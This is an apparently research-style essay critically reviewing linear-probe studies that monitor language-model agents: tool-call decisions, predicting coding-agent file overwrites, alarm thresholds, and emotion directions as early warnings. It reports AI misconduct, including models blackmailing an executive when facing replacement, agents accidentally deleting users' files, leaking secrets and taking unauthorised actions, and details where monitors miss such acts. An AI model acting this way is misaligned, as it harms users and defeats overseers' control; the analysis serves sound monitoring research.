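### Reading need and action

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored the probes on held-out questions with the Matthews coefficient and counted 0.4 as decent performance.

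The call probe passed this mark across most layers and positions in nearly every model, on both arithmetic and factual questions. The need probe passed it on arithmetic in the middle and late layers of most models, but on factual questions only in a small region near the end of the question, mainly in the Llama models. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern over the last five tokens. Its need probe passed the mark at 86% of positions on arithmetic and 40% on factual questions, and its call probe at 99% and 90%.

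Cheng and colleagues suggest that a probe can detect the need for a tool more easily on arithmetic because harder problems look harder. For example, 867 × 671 is visibly more difficult than 21 + 59, whereas a factual question that the model can't answer may look just like one that it can. If so, the arithmetic probe may be estimating difficulty from the number of digits and operations, rather than reading the model's assessment of its own ability. The researchers could have tested this by training a classifier on only the text of the problems, but they did not.

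They also compared the directions of the two probes at each position using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. On arithmetic, the similarity was fairly high in some middle layers of the Qwen models. It fell close to zero in the late layers at the last token, where the model generates the start of its reply. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

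### Following one problem

The problem 867 × 671 is from the arithmetic set. The numbers in this illustration are invented, but the steps follow the researchers' analysis.

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B, working without a calculator, gives the correct answer, 581,757, in six of ten attempts. This counts as needing the calculator. The researchers then make the calculator available and read the last layer's activation at the last token of the question. The need probe gives a probability of 90%, so they count the need as recognised. The model gives a probability of 10% to the marker that starts a call and 40% to the token that begins a direct answer. It chooses the more probable token and answers directly, and may get a digit wrong.

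Cheng and colleagues count this as a failure to turn "cognition", meaning the need probe's reading, into action. If the probe had given 0.1 instead, they would have counted it as a failure of cognition. In both models they traced this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, failures to turn cognition into action were by far the most common. Many occurred when the need probe was very confident, so borderline cases can't explain them. The researchers conclude that the models have a "knowing-doing gap", meaning that they often recognise whether they need a tool but don't act accordingly.

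### Does the model know?

This conclusion treats the need probe's reading as the model's own belief, but the researchers trained the probe to match the true need, and any accurate predictor of need would produce the same pattern. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's actions did not match the true need 41.6% of the time, while the probe was wrong 9.4% of the time. Even if all the probe's errors fell on the mismatched problems, it would still be right on about 77% of them, and each of those would count as a failure to act on knowledge. A formula that predicted need from the number of digits with the same accuracy would show just as large a "gap" between its predictions and the model's actions.

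In a separate experiment, the models first had to state whether a tool was necessary and then answer the question. On arithmetic, their statements correlated only weakly with their actual need, with a Matthews coefficient of 0.07 to 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B stated that it needed no tool for any of the factual questions. Yet the models' actions on arithmetic mostly agreed with their statements, and Qwen3-8B acted against its statement in only 2.1% of cases. Requiring a statement also changed the models' actions, reversing Qwen3-8B's choice on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

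Cheng and colleagues give little weight to these statements because language models are poor at reporting their internal states. That is reasonable, but the experiment still doesn't support the existence of a gap, because the models' stated judgements largely agreed with their actions and the probe differed from both.

### Two directions at right angles

The near-zero cosine is the other main argument for the gap. Cheng and colleagues say it explains the mismatch, because the two signals separate just where the model would need to convert one into the other, but the cosine is weak evidence for this.

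The two directions must differ to some extent because the labels do. A single direction with two thresholds could produce both labels only if every question in the rarer class also belonged to the more common one. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,964 arithmetic problems. It needed the calculator for 578, but didn't call it for 140 of those. Two accurate probes therefore can't share a direction, and the low cosine partly reflects the mismatch between the labels.

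Ordinary cosine also gives equal weight to every dimension, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose three uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01, and two probes have the weights (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, so they are almost at right angles. But nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first dimension, so the two probes would give almost the same readings, with a correlation of 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

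A better measure weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations:

similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This equals the correlation between the scores of probes u and v. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well each measure predicts a probe's AUROC on a data set it was not trained on. The weighted measure explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The problem can be severe in large models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations of 8,192 numbers had an effective dimensionality below 100. Cheng and colleagues report only the ordinary cosine, which also depends on how a probe is fitted, as the unregularised birth-year probe showed.

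The last token is also an unusual place to compare the directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations at the token just before the reply had only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. Information about a request's content was easier to read at other tokens. Reblitz-Richardson therefore regards a separation between content and decision at this position as "architecturally favored" rather than surprising.

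Finally, if a model used its estimate of tool need in the middle layers, it would no longer require that estimate in the last layers. The higher cosine in the middle layers of the Qwen models is consistent with this. Similarly, the last layers of Othello-GPT still represented the board accurately, but editing that representation there no longer changed the move.

### Steering and forcing the call

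Interventions can test whether the model uses either signal. Cheng and colleagues steered two models along the direction of the call probe, only on questions where the original action was a mismatch. They added the direction to produce a missing call and subtracted it to prevent an unnecessary one. The best results from the several strengths they tried were as follows, in per cent of cases corrected.

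| Model and questions | Unnecessary calls prevented | Missing calls produced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 97.0 | 66.2 |

The direction clearly has a strong effect on whether the model calls a tool, although the researchers give no results for random directions of the same size. The direction may act late in the process, by making the marker token more or less likely, so we learn little from the result about how the model chooses.

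The researchers did not steer along the need direction. They argue that such a test would be meaningless because no output faithfully shows what the model believes about its need. But the test could measure how often the model calls the tool. If its calls depend partly on its estimate of need, raising that estimate should make it call more often. An increase would be evidence that estimating need and calling are not completely separate. If calls did not increase, that would support a gap between them, provided the researchers had also searched for a better direction.

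Instead, they used the need probe as an outside controller, forcing the model to produce the marker that starts a call when the probe predicted need and blocking the marker otherwise. The table shows the percentage mismatch on held-out questions. The last column shows the mismatch if the model never called a tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Need probe decides | Never call |
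|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 30.5 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 28.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |

Removing the calculator would have achieved most of the largest drop in mismatch, from 41.6% to 9.4%. The probe contributes much more for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, where never calling the tool would be no improvement. In every row, the new mismatch is the need probe's error rate, since the probe now decides whether to call the tool. The repair shows that the activations contain information a controller can use, but it can't show that the model uses this information, because the model no longer makes the choice.

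Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, measured how a similar repair affected the answers. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it in a single attempt without one, and their probes predicted this need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, so the probes did more than separate obviously easy tasks from obviously hard ones. The probes might still have been detecting which of the 15 kinds of task a model tends to fail. The researchers began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", rather than forcing or blocking a call. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

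Their study also found a more literal gap between knowing and doing. When they instructed Llama-3.3-70B to reason before acting about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. It often wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The model stated its intention in its output, so researchers don't need a probe to infer it.

### Grading the risk of a call

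A probe for tool need can also use labels from outside the model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) labelled each step of recorded multi-step tasks by whether the next action in the data set's reference solution was a tool call. Linear probes on the raw activations predicted this label with 82% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and 81% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their main probes instead used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Accuracy fell to 75% and 71%, but Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because people can inspect the features.

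When GPT-OSS-20B worked through the tasks itself, it missed 34.2% of the tool calls in the reference solutions. The probe detected the need for a tool in about 75% of those cases, almost the same as its 74% detection rate across all steps that required one. The similar rates suggest that the probe detects whether the task requires a tool, largely regardless of whether the model is about to call one. This would make it useful for monitoring missed calls.

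Tatsat and Shater also trained a probe to grade the next call as low, medium or high risk. They assigned the grades by keywords in the tools' names. Searches and lookups counted as low-risk, creating files mostly as medium-risk, and logging in, sending messages and running commands as high-risk. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was 90.3% accurate, but 876 of the 987 test calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would be 88.8% accurate. The difference is clearer in macro F1, which was 0.70 for the probe and 0.31 for always answering "low". The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and graded 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. The version trained on raw activations had a higher macro F1, 0.80.

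On another benchmark, the probe's grades matched the expected grade in only 47% of cases. In one episode about trading shares, the probe rated all five steps as high-risk. One step placed an order, but two others only looked up information. The probe may have been responding to the subject of trading or to the earlier order rather than to the next call. A narrower target, such as one specific command, would at least avoid grouping such different acts under one grade.

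To test which features matter, the researchers zeroed the ten most important for tool need, which reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases. Because this changes only the probe's input, it can't show whether the features influence the model's own decision to call a tool, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Decisions before the visible reasoning

Many newer models reason in writing before they act, so it is unclear when they choose what to do. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, using activations from before the first token of reasoning. The AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the fourth. It fell at around the 5% point of the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80%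 of the time.

The researchers also took the difference between the models' mean activations before they called a tool and before they answered without one, and steered the models along it. At the strongest setting, adding this direction produced a call in 21% to 79% of cases where the model would not have made one, depending on the model and benchmark. Subtracting it prevented 11% to 58% of calls. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

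These results support the claim that the direction influences the decision, and that written reasoning can justify a choice imposed from outside. They are weaker evidence that the model has decided before it reasons. The researchers computed the direction from the early activations but kept adding it while the model was reasoning, so the early activations alone may not have caused the change. A decision can also be predictable before the model has made it. For example, if none of the available tools fits the request, a classifier that sees only the prompt might predict that the model will not call one.

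How early a decision becomes decodable depends on the setting. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied Qwen3-8B as an assistant that must decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. When the model reasoned first, its decision became decodable during the reasoning. In a version they trained to answer directly, the decision was already decodable at the end of the prompt. They warn that such probes are easy to misread. Speaking up was right in only about 13% of cases, so accuracy alone is misleading, and a probe near the end of the reasoning may just be detecting a conclusion the model has already written down.

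### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report a similar separation between judging a request harmful and refusing it. Activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt cluster by whether the model will refuse. To test the judgement separately from refusal, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is less convincing because the refusal direction may promote words such as "No". Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work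 No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed the difference between the two positions across 15 models. But when they reworded the requests, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmfulness better than Zhao and colleagues' detector in every model. Much of the information the detector uses may therefore be available from the text.

Mishra and colleagues also devised a test that could help determine what a probe for tool need detects. They took requests that one model refused and another accepted, and measured how well each model's probe predicted that model's refusals. The two models' labels are opposite on these requests, so if both probes gave the same scores, their AUROCs would add up to 1 (0.7 for one would mean 0.3 for the other). A sum above 1 shows that the probes track something specific to their own models. The same test is possible for tools, because Cheng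 and colleagues' definition often gives two models different labels for the same question. If the sum were close to 1, the need probes would be detecting how hard a question is in general, and there would be little reason to describe their output as a model's self-knowledge.

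## A coding agent about to overwrite a file

A probe for tool calls predicts that a model will act, but the same tool can do very different things. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati chose the narrower target of predicting whether a coding agent's next command will change a file that existed before the agent started. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, published the report in September 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash is a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

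The target matters because people often ask a coding agent to diagnose a bug without changing the existing files, and a single command can violate that instruction.

### A label from the file system

In each episode (one run of the agent), the agent received a copy of a software project's repository and a real bug report from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. It could make up to 40 tool calls. With an "edit" prompt, its task was to fix the bug. With an "investigate" prompt, its task was to write its findings in a new file and leave every existing file unchanged.

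After each call, a program compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the episode. A call counted as an overwrite if it changed or deleted at least one file that was in the snapshot. Creating a file did not count, nor did editing a file that the agent had created earlier. With this rule, nobody has to judge what a command means. Tatsat and Shater made that kind of judgment when they graded the risk of tools by keywords in the tools' names. But the label records what happened to the files, which may differ from what the model was trying to do.

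### A high score from the choice of tool

In the first 300 episodes, the agent had two tools: bash, which runs typed commands, and an edit tool, which replaces a piece of text in a file. A linear probe predicted overwrites with an AUROC of 0.981 on 273 held-out calls.

However, 561 of the 579 overwrites in these episodes used the edit tool, while almost every harmless call used bash. A scorer given only the name of the upcoming tool, with no information about any file, reached an AUROC of 0.959. Such a scorer gives only two values, so its AUROC is the average of the share of overwrites that use the edit tool and the share of harmless calls that don't. For example, shares of 97% and 95% give an AUROC of 0.96.

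Within bash alone, the probe ranked overwrites above harmless calls with an AUROC of 0.968, but a direction that separated the two tools also reached 0.919. Sarfati attributes only 0.875 to overwriting itself, and there were only 18 bash overwrites to test. So the first experiment could not establish whether the probe predicted overwrites or the choice of tool.

### Matched pairs

Sarfati then removed the edit tool and collected another 300 episodes, 200 with the edit prompt and 100 with the investigate prompt. These episodes contained 7,914 bash calls, of which 546 were overwrites.

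| Mechanism | Overwrites | All calls of this kind | Share that were overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python script | 496 | 3,864 | 12.8% |
| In-place text replacement (sed) | 28 | 104 | 26.9% |
| Git, the version-control program | 15 | 39 | 38.5% |
| Text written from the shell | 5 | 19 | 26.3% |
| Copying or moving a file | 2 | 5 | 40.0% |

The agent made most overwrites with a few lines of Python that opened a file and wrote it back. It also used Python for many harmless jobs, so running Python is by itself a weak predictor of an overwrite.

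Sarfati tried to pair each overwrite with a harmless call from a different episode that used the same mechanism, at a similar step and with a similar prompt length. This produced 544 pairs and left out only the two copy-or-move overwrites. The probe then had to tell Python scripts that change the repository's files from Python scripts that don't, instead of just telling Python from other commands.

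The pairs don't control for what the agent has just done. An agent that has found the bug but not yet fixed it is likely to edit a file soon, whereas the harmless example paired with it might come from after the fix. The probe could therefore be recognising the situation without anticipating the action, as probes in other studies have done. A scorer that used only the step, the prompt length and whether the model had written any reasoning reached just 0.576, so these three features are weak predictors. None of the baselines read the whole transcript, which would have been a stricter test.

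### Before the command exists

When the model calls a tool, it writes its reasoning, if any, then a marker token that opens the call, then the tool's name and the command. The probe reads the activation at the marker. By then the model has begun a tool call, but because bash is the only tool, we can't tell from this what the command will do.

GLM-5.3-Flash carries four parallel streams of numbers between its layers, a DeepSeek V4-style design, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Before each attention block, the model merges the streams into one vector of 4,096 numbers, which is the probe's input. Sarfati recorded this vector at 22 layers. He used eight repositories to train the probe and choose its settings, including layer 35, then tested it once on the other four. This split prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising a project's files or coding style.

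| Scorer | Test calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite probe | 350 | 0.986 |
| Overwrite probe, calls with no written reasoning | 194 | 0.978 |
| Overwrite probe, command type removed | 350 | 0.976 |
| Classifier that reads the finished command | 350 | 0.966 |
| Probe trained on command type | 350 | 0.655 |
| Step, prompt length, presence of reasoning | 350 | 0.576 |

The probe gave the overwrite the higher score in 97.7% of the 175 test pairs. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the command-type probe, with a cosine of −0.01. As the tool-use probes showed, a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two probes detect different things. Removing the command-type probe's contribution lowered the AUROC by only 0.01, which is stronger evidence.

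The probe from the first experiment scored 0.940 on the new test calls without any changes. It had therefore learned something about overwriting as well as the choice of tool, although its original score of 0.981 could not separate the two.

### Comparison with the written reasoning

Even at its highest reasoning setting, the model wrote no reasoning before 50% of the bash calls and 58% of the overwrites. On the 156 test calls that did have reasoning, Sarfati compared the probe with several methods that used that text. One was a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which received the reasoning and a description of the setting and estimated the probability that the next command would change an existing file. Another was a classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same kind of calls as the probe.

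| Method | AUROC | Overwrites caught at a 1.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.994 | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 0.893 | 9.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.893 | 14.1% |

The AUROC gap of 0.10 between the probe and the judge has a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.16. The catch rates are less reliable because there were only 92 harmless calls, so a false-alarm rate of 1.1% means one false alarm. Sarfati lists six harmless calls from the test repositories that the judge scored at 90 or more out of 100. In some of them, the model tried to edit a file but failed, so the judge was right about what the model would try to do. Avoiding false alarms on calls like these six requires a very high threshold for the judge.

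The probe also had access to more information than the judge, which saw only the latest reasoning. The probe's activation depends on the whole conversation, including the bug report and the earlier commands and their results. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about a future action that the complete input lacks. A probe may just make that information easier to extract. Sarfati's comparison shows that the probe works better than reading the reasoning, but not whether it works better than reading the full transcript. This matters most for the calls with no reasoning, where the transcript is the only text available.

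A text classifier trained on labelled examples can perform nearly as well as a probe. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent pressure another to reveal a secret, and tried to predict which model call would leak it. Raghav compared each call only with calls from the same scenario and round of conversation. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, a probe at the last token before the output reached an AUROC of 0.98. A word-frequency classifier trained on the latest message reached 0.96, while a language model that read the conversation without training on the task reached only 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over the untrained language model therefore came from training on labelled examples.

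The choice of negative examples can change whether a probe or a text classifier scores higher. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, which determines whether the agent may take a certain action. They read activations after the agent's reasoning and before its tool call. When they compared unauthorised actions with the agent's other actions, the probe scored 0.985 and a trained text classifier 0.916. When they compared unauthorised actions with the same actions in the task that allowed them, the probe scored 0.916 and the classifier 0.945. Sarfati's pairs are more like the first comparison, since they contrast a command that changes a file with one that does something else.

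### Intention and outcome

One episode on Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, shows how the label can differ from what the model is trying to do. The agent wrote a Python script to edit some of the project's files, but began the command by switching to the wrong folder. The script crashed and changed nothing, so the label was "harmless". On its next call, the agent tried to make the same edit by writing the script again without the mistake. This time it changed three files, which counted as an overwrite.

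Sarfati set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of the training overwrites. The alarm then caught 166 of the 177 overwrites in the test repositories and went off falsely on 5 of the 175 matched harmless calls. The false alarms were mostly attempted edits that failed, for example because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. The 11 misses were mostly indirect overwrites. In one, the command ran tests but also used Git to set aside the agent's changes. In others, the command ran a code generator that rewrote files, or a script that the agent had written several turns earlier.

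Sarfati concludes that the probe follows the model's intention to edit an existing file. This fits the errors. Most false alarms were failed edits, but Sarfati does not report how many failed edits raised an alarm, so we can't conclude that most did. The examples below are mixed. The judge's score is out of 100, and the probe's threshold is 0.84.

| What the agent did | Label | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
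| Wrote a script for editing a file, and the command ended in an error | harmless | 92 | 0.17 |
| Tried to fix a file with Python but left it unchanged | harmless | 90 | 0.16 |
| Tried to replace text in a test file but left it unchanged | harmless | 90 | 4.59 |
| Planned several changes but first printed part of a file | harmless | 90 | −6.09 |
| Reran the corrected script on Sphinx | overwrite | 20 | 3.63 |

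Only one of the three unsuccessful edits passed the threshold. Sarfati chose these calls to illustrate the judge's errors, so they are not a fair sample, and the first attempt on Sphinx was not in the probe's data. A better test would label every attempted edit and measure how the probe scores the failed ones. In the call that only printed part of a file, the model's reasoning laid out an edit, which explains the judge's high score, but the edit was not the next step. The probe scored this call very low, which suggests it can distinguish an edit the model is about to make from one it plans for later.

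The label treats a change to a file that the agent created as harmless, but the probe flagged 24 of 40 such edits (60%). Sarfati infers that the probe learned to detect when the agent is about to edit any existing file, rather than only a file that was there before the agent. That description is close but incomplete, because the probe caught 94% of real overwrites and should have flagged these edits about as often if the file's origin made no difference. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate for these edits is unlikely to be above about 75%. The probe may partly distinguish the agent's files from older ones, or edits to temporary scripts may differ in some other way.

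Intention and outcome differ more when an agent deletes files by accident. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redirect the variable for the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A probe that detects an intention to change existing files might miss this, but comparing the files before and after would reveal the damage.

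### How early the warning comes

The overwrite signal is strongest just before the call. Sarfati used a separate probe, trained on the token before the marker, to follow the signal backwards through the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.962 one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier. Some of this decline may come from using the same weights at every position, since the model might store the information differently in the middle of a sentence. At most 40 of the traced calls had any reasoning. Training a new probe at each position would show more clearly when the information becomes available.

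Raghav trained a new probe on the same activations for each question about the future. The table shows AUROC on the development episodes, where each probe predicted leaks in a scenario absent from its training data.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
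| Will it ever leak in this episode? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The type of event is the same in every row, but an event is much harder to predict when it comes after the current call. An overseer would have learned little from these probes about which agents would eventually leak the secret.

Broader properties of a coding agent's work may be weakly predictable further ahead. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, also used SWE-bench Verified, but probed for whether the program would pass its tests. Probes on the model Laguna-XS.2 had an AUROC of about 0.77 for the current program and 0.55 for the program 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues interpret this as a representation of future code. The result could also reflect task difficulty, since an easy bug makes a correct program more likely at every later step. Silva and colleagues did not intervene on the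 activations, and they state that their results don't establish that the model causally uses this information.

### Permission

The agent never overwrote a file when instructed to leave existing files alone, in either the 2,864 investigate calls of the first collection or the 2,110 of the second. It therefore had permission for every overwrite in the evaluation. A model that overwrites a file despite a prohibition might have quite different activations, perhaps because they reflect a conflict between the instruction and the task, or because they no longer encode the instruction.

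One advantage of a narrow target here is that the probe doesn't need to recognise whether an overwrite is forbidden, because whoever instructs the agent already knows. If all changes to existing files are forbidden, an accurate overwrite alarm also detects violations. If some changes are allowed, the probe needs a separate permission check. Raghav's probe had a similar limitation. When Raghav replayed leaking calls under a rule that allowed the agent to share the secret, the median change in the probe's score was zero.

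### The missing intervention

Sarfati's experiments read activations but do not change them, so they show that a coming overwrite can be decoded from activations, not that the model uses the probe's direction to choose its command. A researcher could test this with an interchange on the matched pairs, taking the component along the probe's direction from a harmless call, inserting it at the marker of its overwriting partner, and checking whether the model writes a harmless command instead. If it doesn't, the probe might have found a poor direction, as with birth years, so the researcher should also search for a better one.

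Calls with and without reasoning would need separate tests. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool. On one benchmark, this changed up to 62% of the model's decisions when it reasoned first, but only 29% with reasoning switched off. The same difference might appear in GLM-5.3-Flash, which skips reasoning before about half of its calls.

Fayyazi and colleagues combined a probe with steering, but their results also fail to show that the model uses the direction the probe detects. They used the probe to decide when to steer, but took the steering direction from the difference between acceptable and unacceptable continuations of the same conversation. In Google's Gemma 4, checking every action this way cut the share of episodes with a violation from 68% to 15%. Steering only once often just delayed the violation, since 70% of the violations it initially prevented occurred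 within the next six turns. These results show that the probe was useful for timing the intervention and that the steering direction affected behaviour.

### From a score to an alarm

About 9% of the calls in the edit episodes were overwrites. At Sarfati's threshold, roughly four out of five alarms in such episodes would therefore be correct. In the investigate episodes there was nothing to catch, so every alarm was false. The probe flagged 10 of 600 read-only calls, or 1.7%, which sounds low but adds up over an episode. If the false-alarm rate per call is p and alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n calls is

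1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The investigations averaged 21 calls, which gives about a 30% chance of at least one alarm per investigation. The true chance could be lower if alarms cluster in a few episodes. In Raghav's experiment, a 5% rate per call should have produced an alarm in about 69% of leak-free episodes, but the observed figure was 59%.

Gao therefore recommends setting the threshold for the unit that an alarm interrupts, such as a whole task. Calibration requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks to give 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless tasks will raise an alarm. Even then, the monitor may detect very little. On a test of agents that receive malicious instructions through their tools, one of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

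Sarfati recommends setting the probe's threshold using harmless calls made under the prompts the agent will actually receive, and pairing the probe with an exact safeguard, such as a snapshot of the files or a write-protected copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a more elaborate safeguard, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also lets the agent inspect and undo its changes, which helped agents correct themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Such a system can catch the indirect overwrites that the probe misses, but only after the command has run, while the probe can raise an alarm before the model writes it.

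## When a probe reads the situation and not the coming action

Sarfati's overwrite probe predicts one kind of command just before the model writes it. Other proposed monitors track broader signals, such as whether the model is "misaligned" or "desperate", in the hope that these signals will rise before many kinds of harmful acts. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three internal readouts in three model families to see whether each one predicts a harmful act or only reflects the prompt, how researchers built the examples, or how the conversation has gone so far. Each readout looked convincing by some measure, but none worked reliably as an early warning.

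### High scores from the situation alone

A probe can predict harmful acts well without detecting anything about the acts. Suppose an agent faces 100 risky situations, such as learning that another system will replace it, and 100 ordinary ones, and the probe detects only which kind of situation the agent is in. If the agent acts harmfully in most of the risky situations and few of the ordinary ones, the probe will still predict harmful acts well.

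| Situation | Harmful act follows | No harmful act | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 95 | 0 |

If a score of 1 counts as a prediction of harm, the probe is right in 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 cases, or 87.5%. Always predicting "no harm" would be right in 57.5% of them.

The AUROC is also high, at about 0.88. The 85 harmful and 115 harmless cases make 9,775 pairs. The probe ranks 80 × 95 = 7,600 of them correctly and 5 × 20 = 100 wrongly. The other 2,075 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (7,600 + 1,037.5) / 9,775.

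Within either kind of situation, however, the probe gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and it adds no information for someone who already knows which situations are risky. An alarm based on this probe would go off in all 100 risky situations, including the 20 that end harmlessly, and miss all five harmful acts in ordinary situations.

### A direction that separates two networks

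Fomin and colleagues' first readout was a direction that perfectly separated (AUROC 1.000) the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, from those of the original. But the direction's score stayed below its threshold in all 143 contexts that the researchers examined before the assistant's turn, and in all 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe "prefill", an opening that researchers supply for the model's reply.

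Much of this is explained by the labels used to find the direction, which recorded which of two networks had produced each activation. Someone monitoring a deployed model already knows which network it is, and the answer never changes. Fine-tuning can alter activations in many ways, and any consistent difference is enough to tell the two networks apart, even if it is unrelated to harmful acts.

The zeros show that the threshold doesn't carry over to these cases. The direction might still score slightly higher before harmful replies than before harmless ones, and a lower threshold might then detect some of the harmful replies. But the perfect AUROC is no reason to expect this, because it comes from a different comparison.

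### Probes that recognise the domain

The second test came closer to predicting behaviour. Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of unsafe prefills. The probes identified the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

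An AUROC of 0.801 does not by itself show that a probe reads the coming action, because the situation-only probe in the example reached 0.88 and beat the majority guess by 30 points. If Llama continues unsafe text more often in some domains than in others, a probe can partly predict its behaviour by recognising the domain.

Training on a single domain removes this shortcut, because the domain is then the same in every example. When Fomin and colleagues trained probes on one domain and tested them on another, transfer was zero or negative in five of the six combinations, so what those probes had learned was mostly specific to their training domain. A probe could still be useful within that domain, and the AUROC there would measure this. Transfer measures whether the probe will work in situations missing from its training data.

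### Emotion directions and blackmail

The third readout builds on Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. On eight test prompts, the values of these directions just before the reply correlated strongly with their values during the reply (r = 0.87). Values at the end of the user's message correlated less strongly with those during the reply (r = 0.59). The directions therefore seem to reflect something about the coming reply as well as the user's mood, at least over the 20 tokens sampled.

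Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model acts as an email assistant. It learns that another system will replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Anthropic suggests that a spike in directions like "desperate" could serve as an early warning. It also suggests that these directions might be more useful than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours because they are more general, which is an argument for choosing a broad target.

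Fomin and colleagues examined emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, using a blackmail scenario in which the harmful act is a tool call. The directions had sensible meanings. But across two versions of the scenario with the same opening, the model's states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed.

The two versions had to produce the same scores during their shared opening, because in a language model of this kind the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A high "desperate" score during the opening therefore describes the scenario the versions share and can't indicate which way the model will act once they diverge. No probe, whatever its target, could have told the versions apart at that point, so the result isn't evidence against emotion directions in particular.

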